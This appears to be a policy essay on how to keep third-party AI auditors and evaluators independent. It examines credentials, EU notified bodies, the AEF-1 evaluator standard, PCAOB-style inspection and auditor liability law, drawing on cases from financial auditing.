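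The developer usually chooses the notified body and pays for the assessment. Most high-risk systems sold as separate products don't need a notified body. The maker of a hiring tool, for example, can check its own compliance. Among these standalone systems, notified bodies mainly assess biometric ones such as facial recognition, and even for those, a developer that has fully applied the official technical standards can often avoid using one. If police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority replaces the notified body. Notified bodies will have more work with AI inside products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

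The main rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. A text from the Council of the European Union gives as reasons the late preparation of technical standards and delays in setting up national systems for assessing compliance. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the new timetable:

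| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | The rules start to apply to standalone high-risk systems |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies that already assess regulated products to apply for designation under the AI Act, where they need it |
| 2 August 2028 | The rules start to apply to high-risk AI in regulated products |

A body that applies at the last moment will have only about six months to get its designation and assess its first products before the rules for those products apply.

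### How a credential could make honesty pay

Suppose a credential holder has found a serious flaw and the client wants it left out of the report. The credential gives the holder a strong reason to refuse if four things are true:

1. The holder needs the credential to do the work.
2. Someone other than the client can withdraw it.
3. That body is likely to withdraw it from a holder who gives in to a client.
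4. Losing it would cost the holder more than losing the client.

The hypothetical auditor from the section on independence shows how these fit together. It has six clients, each worth $1 million a year. Angering one would cost it $4 million (L), a scandal would cost it $20 million (S), and the chance of discovery (p) is 10%. Staying silent therefore has an expected cost of $2 million, which is less than the $4 million cost of honesty. With L and p unchanged, S would have to exceed $40 million for honesty to cost less.

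Withdrawing a licence could raise it that far. An auditor can try to find new clients after an ordinary scandal, but not without a licence. It then loses the full $6 million a year for as long as it had expected to stay in business, which is $42 million over seven years or $60 million over ten.

This assumes that the licensing body withdraws the licence every time it learns of misconduct. If it did so in only one case out of five, the auditor would lose $60 million in that case and only the $20 million from the scandal in the other four. The average loss would be $28 million and the expected penalty $2.8 million, so staying silent would be profitable again. To prevent that, the body would have to withdraw the licence in more than half of the cases it discovers, however difficult its entry exam is.

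A personal licence does have one advantage over rules for firms. A partner whose career depends on one client, as some did at Arthur Andersen, could also lose that career by approving improper accounts. However, Andersen's senior auditors were licensed, and the threat of losing their licences may have had little effect on them. They may have thought it was unlikely to happen, or they may have convinced themselves that Enron's accounts were acceptable.

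### Testing the credentials

The table shows whether each credential meets the four conditions. The answers in the last two columns are judgements, because there is little public evidence on how often these bodies discipline anyone.

| Credential | Needed for the work? | Who can withdraw it? | Is withdrawal likely after giving in to a client? | Does losing it cost more than losing the client? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
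| IAPP's AIGP | No | The IAPP | Unlikely, as there is no conflict-of-interest rule | Probably not |
| ISACA's AI audit certificate | No | ISACA | Unclear | Not by itself, though an accountant's underlying licence might |
| ForHumanity's scheme | Only to use ForHumanity's criteria | ForHumanity | Possible, as it inspects working papers | Only for firms that depend on these audits |
| Red-team certificates | No | The training company | Unlikely, as they certify skill | No |
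| Accreditation to certify against ISO/IEC 42001 | No, but customers may ask for it | The national accreditation body | Possible | Perhaps, for a specialist certifier |
| EU notified body status | Yes, where the Act requires a notified body | The national authority | Unknown for AI | Probably, for a specialist body |

In-house governance officers would get the least protection. The IAPP, which sells the AIGP certificate, advertises that holders earn 26% more, but this is only a correlation. Suppose the certificate does cause the whole gap, so that someone who would otherwise earn $100,000 earns $126,000. Losing the certificate would then cost $26,000 a year, while losing the job and spending six months out of work would cost $63,000, more than two years of the certificate's benefit. An officer who considered only money should therefore worry more about the employer than about the IAPP.

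ForHumanity does better because it has rules on conflicts of interest and a way to detect bad audits. It is weaker on the first condition, because clients could keep using a firm that it had suspended for being too lenient, and some might prefer such a firm.

Notified bodies come closest to meeting all four conditions, but their record in medical devices is mixed. European manufacturers have long needed a notified body's approval for many devices, and national authorities could withdraw a body's designation. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* approached several notified bodies, posing as the makers of a hip implant whose design they had based on one that had already harmed patients. A representative of one body told them that it was on the side of manufacturers, not patients, so it apparently saw little danger of losing its designation.

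The EU then tightened its supervision. There had been about 80 notified bodies for medical devices, but only about 20 had qualified under the stricter rules when they took effect in May 2021. Manufacturers faced long waits, and the EU later extended its deadlines. The shortage hurt patients waiting for new devices, but it probably helped independence. L falls when a notified body has a queue of customers, because it can replace a customer that leaves.

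### What licensing does to quality and price

Economists have studied licensing for many kinds of workers, from dentists to florists. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2013 that licensed American workers earned about 18% more than similar workers without a licence. A 2015 White House review concluded that licensing often raises prices and that most studies find no improvement in quality. Midwifery is one important exception. Mark Anderson and colleagues found that maternal deaths fell by roughly 6–7% when American states and cities began to license midwives in the early twentieth century. Licensing seems most useful where untrained people are doing serious harm.

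John Barrios studied public accounting, a profession much closer to AI auditing. Starting in the 1980s, American states raised the education required for a public accountant's licence from about four years of college to five. Fewer people entered the profession, and those who stayed away included strong candidates as well as weak ones. Accountants who qualified under the stricter rule did no better in their later careers. An AI auditing licence that required a particular degree could easily have the same effect.

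None of these studies measured independence. Researchers often judge quality by complaints or customer satisfaction, which would be a poor measure for auditors because the auditee may be happiest with a lenient auditor. New York's emissions-testing garages are more relevant, since they needed licences and still passed more cars when they had more competitors nearby.

Independence depends more on how strictly a profession disciplines its members than on how strictly it controls entry, and research on discipline is also discouraging. For *The Licensing Racket* (2025), the law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth observed American licensing boards, which consist mostly of members of the occupation they regulate. She argues that the boards are strict about who may enter but lenient towards members who harm the public.

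Economists criticise licensing for raising the fees that clients pay, but those fees could help keep auditors honest. If licensed auditors earn more than they could in other jobs, they have more to lose by misbehaving. The higher fees are a reasonable price for honest audits, but they are wasted if the licensing body never takes a licence away.

### Exam fees, old syllabuses and missing experts

The organisations that issue certificates earn money from them. *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (Faveri, Auld and Renckens, 2024) warned that competition between certification programmes could lower their standards, because issuers would be tempted to train people faster and more cheaply. Issuers also lose income when they expel a certificate holder or firm that pays them. The IAPP charges AIGP holders who aren't members $250 every two years to keep the certificate, and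 ForHumanity collects fees when its licensed firms earn audit revenue.

The IAPP's *Certification FAQs* explains that accreditation requires the association to separate its training and certification departments. This stops trainers from seeing the exam, but the IAPP still benefits from having many certificate holders. Issuers have a good reason to keep the exam difficult, because employers may ignore a certificate that anyone can get. But they have less reason to discipline certificate holders, because an employer who wants an obliging governance officer won't mind if the issuer never disciplines anyone. Faveri and colleagues want governments to set minimum requirements for training and credentials. Those requirements would help most if they also covered discipline.

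The IAPP makes exam candidates promise that for three years they won't help create a competing certificate. This may slow competition to offer easier exams, but it also applies to candidates who want to write a stricter one.

AI syllabuses go out of date quickly. When the IAPP released its first AIGP syllabus, it expected to review it every six months. It now updates its exams once a year and changes about 10% to 15% of the content. The current AIGP syllabus, which includes AI laws, took effect in February 2026, and by the end of July the EU had moved its main deadline for high-risk systems by 16 months. Technical knowledge can go out of date even faster. A rule against softening a finding to please a client does not go out of date, and an auditor's basic skills, such as tracing a claim back to its evidence, last much longer than knowledge of current law or technology. Because those skills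 last, ISACA has good reason to add AI to an existing audit qualification.

A compulsory licence could also silence able critics. In 2017 Oregon's engineering board fined Mats Järlström $500 for practising engineering without a licence after he sent officials his analysis of how long traffic lights should stay yellow. He had an engineering degree from Sweden. A federal court later ruled in his favour on free speech grounds, and in 2020 a professional society of traffic engineers adopted a formula based on his work. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had no auditing licence when they exposed errors in commercial face analysis systems. Lawmakers could avoid silencing such critics by requiring a licence only for audits that satisfy a legal duty, and leaving everyone free to test products and publish the results.

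The small number of specialists is a harder problem. Only a few hundred people work full time in frontier assessment, and many learned on the job. A licence that required five years of formal audit experience might exclude most of them and leave the work to accountants who have never tested a model. One solution is to license only the person who signs the report and let them bring in unlicensed specialists. The signatory would have a licence to lose, but would depend on the specialists to spot the danger. Another solution is to give experienced evaluators provisional licences while the profession works out what to examine.

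### Licensing the people who build AI

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes licensing AI engineers instead of auditors. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, she argues that AI causes harm partly because engineers either don't know how to build better systems or have employers who tell them not to. Under her proposal, engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products. They would develop technical standards for particular uses of AI and police their own profession as doctors do.

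This would close the gap that the industrial exemption leaves in American engineering. Suppose a manager tells an engineer to skip a safety test, and the engineer refuses. The manager couldn't hand the job to someone without a licence, and any licensed replacement would face the same discipline. The refusal would therefore be harder to get around, although the company could still fire the engineer.

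The proposal depends heavily on the third condition. The engineers who know enough to judge a frontier developer's work mostly work for that developer or its rivals, so they would be disciplining colleagues and possible future colleagues. Blame is also hard to assign when hundreds of people contribute to one model. Civil engineering deals with this by having a licensed engineer approve and seal the plans. A similar rule could require a named engineer to approve each major AI release and risk losing their licence over that approval.

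Software engineers have shown little interest in optional licences. American licensing boards introduced a professional exam in software engineering in 2013 and dropped it after 2019. Only 81 candidates had taken the exam when the boards announced that decision. Employers rarely asked for the licence, so engineers gained little from it. Many more people would get a licence if it were compulsory, but lawmakers would have to decide who counts as an AI engineer, and companies might move some of the work abroad.

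Others have suggested licensing the companies. Sam Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the development of the most capable models and be able to revoke the licence. This would give developers a strong reason to follow safety standards, but it could also make it harder for their auditors to be independent. A developer that could lose its licence over a bad report would have much more reason to pressure the auditor, and a developer that chose its own auditor would have a strong reason to pick a lenient one.

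## Professional bodies and inspection of auditors

A licence gives an auditor a reason to be honest only if somebody is likely to notice dishonest work. In the earlier example, where a scandal would cost the auditor $20 million (S), silence was more profitable because the chance of discovery (p) was just 10%, and honesty would have been more profitable only if p exceeded 20%. Many professional bodies never look at their members' work, although people who want AI auditing to become a profession often expect such a body to make discovery likely enough.

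### Speaking, standards, discipline and inspection

A professional body can speak for its members, for example by writing to legislators about a bill. It can set standards, such as a rule that nobody may audit a company in which they own shares, and discipline members who break them. It can also inspect members' work by sending someone to read the files behind a finished audit, even if nobody has complained.

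A professional body doesn't affect the calculation by speaking for its members. Standards help somewhat, because it is hard to show that an audit was bad without them. Discipline raises S, and inspection raises p. Complaints are a poor substitute for inspection, because the people a lenient audit might harm usually never see the evidence.

### The bodies that AI's checkers have so far

The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors began in 2023. Matsakis reports in *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* that it planned a code of conduct, training courses and eventually a certificate. These plans are typical of a new professional association, and none of them involves reviewing anyone's audits.

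The AI Evaluator Forum, founded in December 2025, now has twelve member organisations. Transluce, the non-profit lab that is about to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, founded and chairs the forum, according to the lab's *Governance* page. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of the lab's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees. These were unrestricted donations from individuals, who can't withdraw all their funding at once as a single client can. Still, 32% is well above the share of revenue from one client that worries auditors in other fields, and many of these donors presumably own shares that could lose value after an unfavourable evaluation.

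Several other members have similar ties. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces how money passes from investors in AI companies through charities to evaluators, and how staff move between all three. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the bodies that checked oil companies. The comparison is a fair point about appearances, but it doesn't show that any evaluation was lenient.

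The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a non-profit that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. It promotes auditing but doesn't represent auditors. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff over two years. Its funders included Coefficient Giving, Halcyon Futures and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business that could benefit if audits became common. Some current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies also donated. AVERI supported the Illinois audit bill, which the governor signed in July, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). From 2028, the law requires yearly audits of frontier developers with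 more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must also publish summaries.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to serve companies that use AI as well as those that build it, and to cover everyday harms as well as catastrophes. Kalkar, Chowdhury and their colleagues all list the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation as an affiliation, and two of them also work for Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company.

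| Body | Known sources of money | Main job so far | Known sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Association of Algorithmic Auditors | Unclear | Speaking for auditors; planning a code and a certificate | None |
| AI Evaluator Forum | Unclear for the forum itself; its chair, Transluce, relies partly on donations from AI company employees | Setting standards; speaking for evaluators | None |
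| AVERI | Charities, individuals and an AI insurer | Research and advocacy | None; it has no members to discipline |
| Independent AI Evaluation Foundation | Unclear | Research and advocacy | None |

These bodies are young, so the absence of sanctions is not alarming. But none of them is known to inspect evaluators' files, and without inspections or complaints they would have little basis for a sanction.

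### What AEF-1 requires

The forum's main product is AEF-1, a roughly 19-page standard for third-party evaluations, published on 4 December 2025. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were early users. Evaluators apply the standard by filling in a checklist themselves.

The standard treats access as a condition of a credible evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues draw on the standard when they list the evidence an evaluator may need, such as records of a system's intermediate states, and when they describe developers who allow very little time for testing. An evaluator can't force a developer to provide more evidence or time, so a standard for evaluators can at most get evaluators to refuse the job or disclose what they lacked.

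Section 2.2 requires that the company under evaluation has not exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Under section 2.3, evaluators must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it. Anyone who directly owns shares in the company, or whose immediate family does, must also stay out of the evaluation. This is stricter than the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, which would ban such shares only for lead auditors.

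Section 2.2 doesn't mention control by a competitor. In Bak-Coleman's example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now helps assess OpenAI's training. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't disqualify Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for writing medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

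Disclosure is the weakest part of AEF-1. One question on the checklist is whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. METR answered "No" for its November assessment of Anthropic, although one evaluator had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. The answer was accurate, and METR disclosed the talks elsewhere in its report. But AEF-1 has no question about job talks, whereas California's new law would have barred that evaluator from having them during a covered audit.

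The checklist also leaves out former employment, so it didn't show that someone who had recently left OpenAI worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The science journal *PNAS* requires contributors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. The forum could close both gaps by adding two questions.

Publishing the completed checklist is useful because readers can see which conditions an evaluator says it met, but it doesn't guarantee that the evaluator could publish freely. METR attached one to the *Frontier Risk Report*, even though it needed the companies' approval to disclose non-public information.

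A false answer on the checklist has no obvious penalty beyond embarrassment. The AI Evaluator Forum said in its September open letter that conditions like these should be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced", and AEF-1 still falls short of this. The forum has twelve member organisations, many with friends and former colleagues in common, so it might also find it awkward to expel one.

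### Britain starts with a code of ethics

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to improve AI assurance: certifying or registering the people who do the work, certifying their methods, or accrediting the firms. It preferred to start with the people because the other two need technical standards that were not ready.

In its roadmap, the government planned to bring together professional bodies, standards organisations and others to write a voluntary code of ethics, and then a framework of the skills assurance workers need. Both were meant to prepare for a later certification or registration scheme. The government also promised £11 million for research into new assurance methods. It did not commit to a compulsory scheme or to a body that would inspect assurance work.

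This order makes sense if the main problem is incompetence. Buyers can't tell good providers from bad ones, and a skills framework would help them do so. The order does much less to address dependence, because a voluntary code doesn't bind a firm that never signs it. Financial auditors in the United States had a code, examinations and licences for most of the twentieth century, and they offer the best evidence on what inspection adds.

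### Accountants reviewing accountants

In 1977, when Congress was considering tighter control of auditors, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants set up a section for firms that audited public companies. Another accounting firm reviewed each member's work every three years. The firm under review normally chose and paid the reviewer, and the largest firms mostly reviewed one another. Reviewers avoided audits that were already the subject of a lawsuit, where the worst mistakes were most likely to be. None of the largest firms failed a review in the scheme's 25 years, and Arthur Andersen passed one shortly before it collapsed.

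A Public Oversight Board, funded by the profession, supervised the scheme. In January 2000, an investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers reported more than 8,000 breaches of the rules against owning shares in audit clients. The board planned special reviews of whether the other big firms were following those rules, but that May the institute's section told the board it wouldn't pay for them. The board dissolved itself in 2002.

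Peer review had some value. Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox (2005) found that accounting firms gained clients after a clean review and lost them after a critical one. Those with critical reviews were mostly small firms, since the biggest ones always passed. So some companies preferred an auditor with a good record, and publishing the results gave firms a reason to earn one. The scheme failed where the reviewer was a rival that would soon be reviewed itself.

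### Inspectors with legal powers

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal, sets auditing standards, inspects firms and disciplines them. It leaves lobbying to the profession's own associations. A firm must register with the PCAOB to audit companies listed in the United States. Each year the board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients, and it inspects most others at least once every three years. It can fine a firm, bar an accountant or revoke a firm's registration. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million, a record, after hundreds of staff had shared answers to internal training tests and the firm had misled investigators.

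Public companies and brokers fund the board through compulsory fees, so they can't refuse to pay when they dislike an inspection report, as the accountants' institute did in 2000.

Inspectors pick several dozen audits a year at each of the four biggest firms and look hardest at the riskiest parts. They record a serious deficiency when the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. Across all inspected firms, the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency was 34% in 2021, 40% in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four biggest firms, it fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024.

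These deficiency rates are hard to interpret. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better than the ones inspected. A deficiency means the auditor did too little work, and the accounts may still be correct. A high rate could also reflect strict inspectors. But after two decades of inspections, the rates are much worse than anything peer review suggested about the big firms.

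Better evidence comes from foreign companies listed in the United States. Their auditors must follow American rules, but for years China, Switzerland and several EU countries refused to let PCAOB inspectors in. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with auditors that it couldn't. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its internal controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulation. Both groups followed the same standards, and clients chose and paid both, so the difference is good evidence that inspection itself makes auditors stricter. However, the countries also differed in other ways that Lamoreaux could only partly allow for.

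Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings announcements once the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) began inspecting their auditors, which suggests that investors trusted the reported earnings more. But Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman (2010) found that companies choosing an auditor paid little attention to the PCAOB's reports, although they had responded to the earlier peer reviews. One reason may be that the PCAOB publishes less. It doesn't name the clients whose audits were deficient, and it keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

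A firm can do badly in inspections and still grow. In May 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission shut down BF Borgers, a small Colorado firm, for what it called massive fraud affecting more than 1,500 filings. Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) had already found serious faults in its audits, but the firm had kept attracting clients.

Inspectors may also want a job with the firms they inspect. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of its audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly through people it had hired from the PCAOB. Its staff then reviewed the files for some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019.

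The PCAOB is well protected from the companies that pay for it but not from politicians who think it too strict, and its independence has weakened recently. The SEC appoints the board's members and has been able to remove them at will since a 2010 Supreme Court decision. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, but the provision was dropped in the Senate. In July the SEC's new chairman pushed out the head of the PCAOB, Erica Williams. In January 2026 the SEC named a largely new board under Jim Logothetis, a retired partner of EY, one of the four biggest audit firms. It also approved a 2026 budget about 9% below the previous year's and roughly halved the board chair's salary.

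### How often inspectors would have to look

An inspectorate that read the files of one AI audit in six and recognised a softened finding half the time would catch about 8% of dishonest auditors. The hypothetical auditor already faced a 10% chance of discovery by other means, so the overall chance, p, would rise to 17.5%. The expected penalty for silence would then be $3.5 million, still less than the $4 million cost of honesty. If the inspectorate read one audit in four, p would be just over 21%, and silence would have a higher expected cost than honesty.

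That assumes an inspector's finding does as much damage to the auditor as a public scandal, which may not be true under rules like the PCAOB's. If a confidential finding cost the auditor only $5 million in repeated work and lost business, inspecting one audit in four would raise the expected penalty from $2 million to only about $2.6 million. The inspectorate would have to read nearly every audit to make honesty more profitable than dishonesty.

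A small team could feasibly read the file on every frontier AI audit, because only a handful of developers are likely to need one each year under the Illinois law. American companies, by contrast, produce thousands of sets of audited accounts a year. The evaluators would know in advance that their files would be read.

Inspection can also catch unintended bias, which penalties do little to deter. An inspector who reads the same evidence without a client in mind might notice the bias and send the report back.

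### An auditor of auditors for AI

Some auditors wanted outside scrutiny of their own work before most of these organisations existed. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, draws on a survey of 152 people who did algorithmic audits or related work, and on interviews with ten leading figures. Hardly any respondents thought existing regulation was sufficient. The paper recommends compulsory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of the main findings, notice to people affected by algorithmic decisions, reporting of real harms and a role for the people most at risk. It also recommends a formal way to evaluate and perhaps accredit auditors.

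Governments have since acted on some of this. New York City, the EU and Illinois now require certain audits and some publication of results, and California will register auditors. Progress on evaluating the auditors themselves has been slower. Kalkar and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that there were not yet criteria or institutions for accrediting or certifying AI evaluators.

Brundage and colleagues propose to fill the gap in stages. AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would first pay for public studies of how good existing audits are. The evaluation field would then set up an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. Finally, policymakers would create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would have final authority over its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

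Tiers make sense because audits differ in how much they can establish. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which is about the best anyone does today, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The next level requires more confidential information and a look at the whole company. At the top level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. An evaluator could be qualified for the first level but not the second.

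Kalkar and colleagues propose an oversight body that would review a mix of random audits, high-stakes audits and audits that had drawn credible complaints. If a conclusion lacked support, the auditor would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. An auditor with serious or repeated failures would get no new assignments and could lose its official status. The body would never evaluate AI systems itself, so it wouldn't compete with the firms it inspected.

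They also borrow an idea from forensic laboratories, which sometimes slip test samples into an analyst's normal work. An evaluator might receive a model with a known flaw without being told it was a test. This would measure leniency as well as skill, because the examiners would know the right answer. Embedded evaluators would be difficult to test this way because they know the company and its models too well to be fooled easily.

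The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single organisation that would accredit and fund evaluators.

One objection to all these plans is that inspectors would have no agreed standards to apply. When the PCAOB opened, it could adopt the accounting profession's existing rules and revise them later. AI oversight has no comparable rules, and most of the literature that Davis and colleagues reviewed was still proposing new methods. The international network of government institutes finished its first guidance for third-party evaluators only in July 2026, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). That guidance, NAAIMES (2026), covers only automated tests, not interviews, internal records or most of what embedded evaluators do.

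An inspector can catch an evaluator that softened its report even without a complete rulebook. The inspector could tell from the file whether the evaluator disclosed its conflicts of interest, whether it dropped a worrying result between the first draft and the last, and whether the evidence supported the conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues would start with what an oversight body can already check and add requirements as methods improve. Inspectors would still struggle with honest disagreements, such as over whether a test result means a model is dangerous.

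The shortage of experts is harder to overcome. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of evaluators who overlap heavily with the AI companies' staff and often think alike about risk. Evaluation organisations also share people with one another. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board, advised Transluce when it started, co-founded the insurer that helps to fund AVERI, and contributed to the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues. This is not improper, and a new field needs such people. But an inspectorate that recruited from the same pool would have friends judging friends, as peer review did, and some of its staff would probably hope to work for the organisations they inspected.

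The inspectorate could hire people from outside the field for part of the work. A forensic scientist or bank examiner could follow the evidence through a file and notice a missing result without knowing how to build a frontier model. It would need AI specialists mainly for technical disputes, and it could pay them well enough to stay and impose a cooling-off period when they left.

Large firms might also capture the system. More than 600 small firms stopped auditing public companies in the years around the PCAOB's creation. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that the departing firms had done worse work than the small firms that stayed, so their departure probably improved the average audit. In AI, however, the small organisations include many of the best evaluators. Accreditation rules that required a compliance department would suit EY much better than a non-profit with 20 staff. Kalkar and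 colleagues would let a small evaluator meet the same requirement with written procedures and conflict-of-interest declarations. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

The heaviest penalty is also less credible in a market with few auditors. After Andersen collapsed, American officials were reluctant to destroy another big accounting firm. In 2005 prosecutors let KPMG settle a criminal case over tax shelters for $456 million, partly because a conviction might have put the firm out of business. If only three organisations can test a frontier model for loss of control, withdrawing accreditation from one would leave the other two with more work than they could do, and all three would know that the inspectorate was unlikely to do it. The inspectorate's most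 effective sanction would probably be to publish a report that names the audit and explains what the evaluator left out.

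## Liability for auditors

Officials may hesitate to shut down one of the few organisations that can test a frontier model. A lender who lost money or a patient who was hurt because of a bad audit has no such worry, and can sometimes sue the auditor. Damages add to S, the loss an auditor suffers if somebody discovers its silence. Lawsuits can also raise p, the chance of discovery, because American courts let each side demand the other's documents.

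### Why punish the checker

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people who neither committed misconduct nor were its main beneficiaries, but could have prevented it. A gatekeeper can block misconduct by refusing to cooperate. For example, if a company needs a clean audit before it can sell shares, its auditor can hold up the sale by refusing to sign. The auditor should also be easier to deter than the company's managers, because it earns only a fee from a fraud that could make them rich.

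Kraakman thought this kind of liability made sense only under four conditions:

1. Ordinary penalties don't deter the wrongdoers.
2. Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to step in.
3. Gatekeepers can reliably stop the misconduct, whatever the wrongdoer would prefer.
4. The law can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

AI auditors have the most trouble with the third condition. A developer can usually release a model without an audit or switch to another auditor. Even the new Illinois law requires only a yearly audit, not a favourable one before each release.

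John Coffee's *Gatekeepers: The Professions and Corporate Governance* (2006) is about professionals who lend their reputation to a company so that investors will trust it. Coffee argued that American auditors became too compliant in the 1990s partly because they had less to fear from lawsuits. In 1994 the Supreme Court ended private suits against people who had only helped someone else commit securities fraud. The next year Congress made the remaining suits harder to bring and let many defendants pay only their own share of the damages. At the same time, consulting work was making each client more valuable, so auditors had more to lose by angering one.

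An auditor can be legally liable in several ways. Suppose an auditor reports that the imaginary hiring system's shortlisting rates for men and women differ by at most three percentage points, when the real gap is six.

- Under negligence, the auditor pays if it took less care than a competent auditor would have and this caused a loss.
- Under fraud, it pays if it knew the report was false or had no honest belief in it. This is harder to prove.
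- Under strict liability, it pays because the report was wrong, however careful it was. Scholars who favour this usually want a cap. Coffee proposed a multiple of the highest annual revenue the auditor had recently earned from the client.
- Under regulatory penalties, a public body fines the auditor or bars it from the work, and the victims may get nothing.

*AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) describes some practical advantages of strict liability. A court doesn't have to work out what a careful auditor would have done, and an auditor can't use its contract with the client to limit a third party's claim. But neither the United States nor Germany adopted strict liability for auditors after their big accounting scandals. After the payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 with €1.9 billion missing, Germany raised the limit on a negligent auditor's liability to a listed company from €4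 million to €16 million, and removed the limit for gross negligence. Only the audited company can claim under these rules, so investors gained no new right to sue.

### Who could sue an AI auditor

The client has the simplest case because it has a contract with the auditor. But it has the least reason to sue over a lenient report, which is often what its managers wanted. Such suits tend to come later, from new owners or whoever takes over a bankrupt company.

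Lenders, investors and customers have a reason to sue an auditor but usually have no contract with it. The leading American case is *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). The accounting firm Touche, Niven had certified the accounts of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, and supplied 32 signed copies. It knew that Stern would show them to lenders, but not which lenders. The accounts put Stern's net worth at about $1.07 million, but Stern was insolvent. Ultramares lent it money and lost much of it. A jury awarded Ultramares about $187,000 for negligence, but New York's highest court rejected the award. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared exposing accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The court did allow a new trial for fraud, so people with no contract could still sue an auditor that did not genuinely believe its own certificate.

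Courts later relaxed this rule to different degrees. New York lets a lender sue for negligence if the auditor knew the lender would rely on the report for a particular purpose and showed that knowledge in its dealings with the lender. Many other states also allow claims by members of a limited group to whom the auditor knows the client intends to show the report. In 1983 New Jersey's highest court went further and allowed claims by anyone whose reliance was reasonably foreseeable, but the legislature reversed this in 1995.

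California had also tried the broader rule, but its Supreme Court abandoned it in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), a case brought by investors in Osborne Computer, an early maker of portable computers. The court limited ordinary negligence claims to clients, but allowed people a report is meant to influence to sue over careless misstatements in it. It reasoned that the client prepares the accounts and controls the evidence, that investors can pay for their own checks, and that wider liability might drive auditors away from risky companies. By analogy, a hospital might have a claim if an AI auditor knew that the developer wanted to use the report to win that hospital's business, but probably not if the hospital just found the report online.

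These limits were designed for financial losses, and courts have been more willing to hear claims for physical injury. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman who had slipped in new shoes sued the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* because she had relied on the magazine's seal of approval when she bought them. A California appeal court let her claim proceed. A patient injured by a certified diagnostic tool could make a similar argument, but may never have seen the certificate. The patient would also have to show that a careful audit would have found the flaw and that someone would then have acted on it.

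European courts have already considered whether a certifier is liable for missing a client's fraud. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, and the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, acting as PIP's notified body, had approved its procedures. A patient argued that unannounced visits or checking PIP's invoices would have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that the law then in force imposed no general duty to do either, and left the question of compensation to national law. Langenbucher recounts that German courts then cleared TÜV Rheinland, while French courts found it negligent for the same conduct under the same EU directive.

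The EU's AI Act could easily produce the same split. It generally requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but Langenbucher points out that the Act doesn't make clear whether the insurance must cover injured people or only the developer. The EU's new product liability rules cover software makers but not those who certify the software. In October 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.

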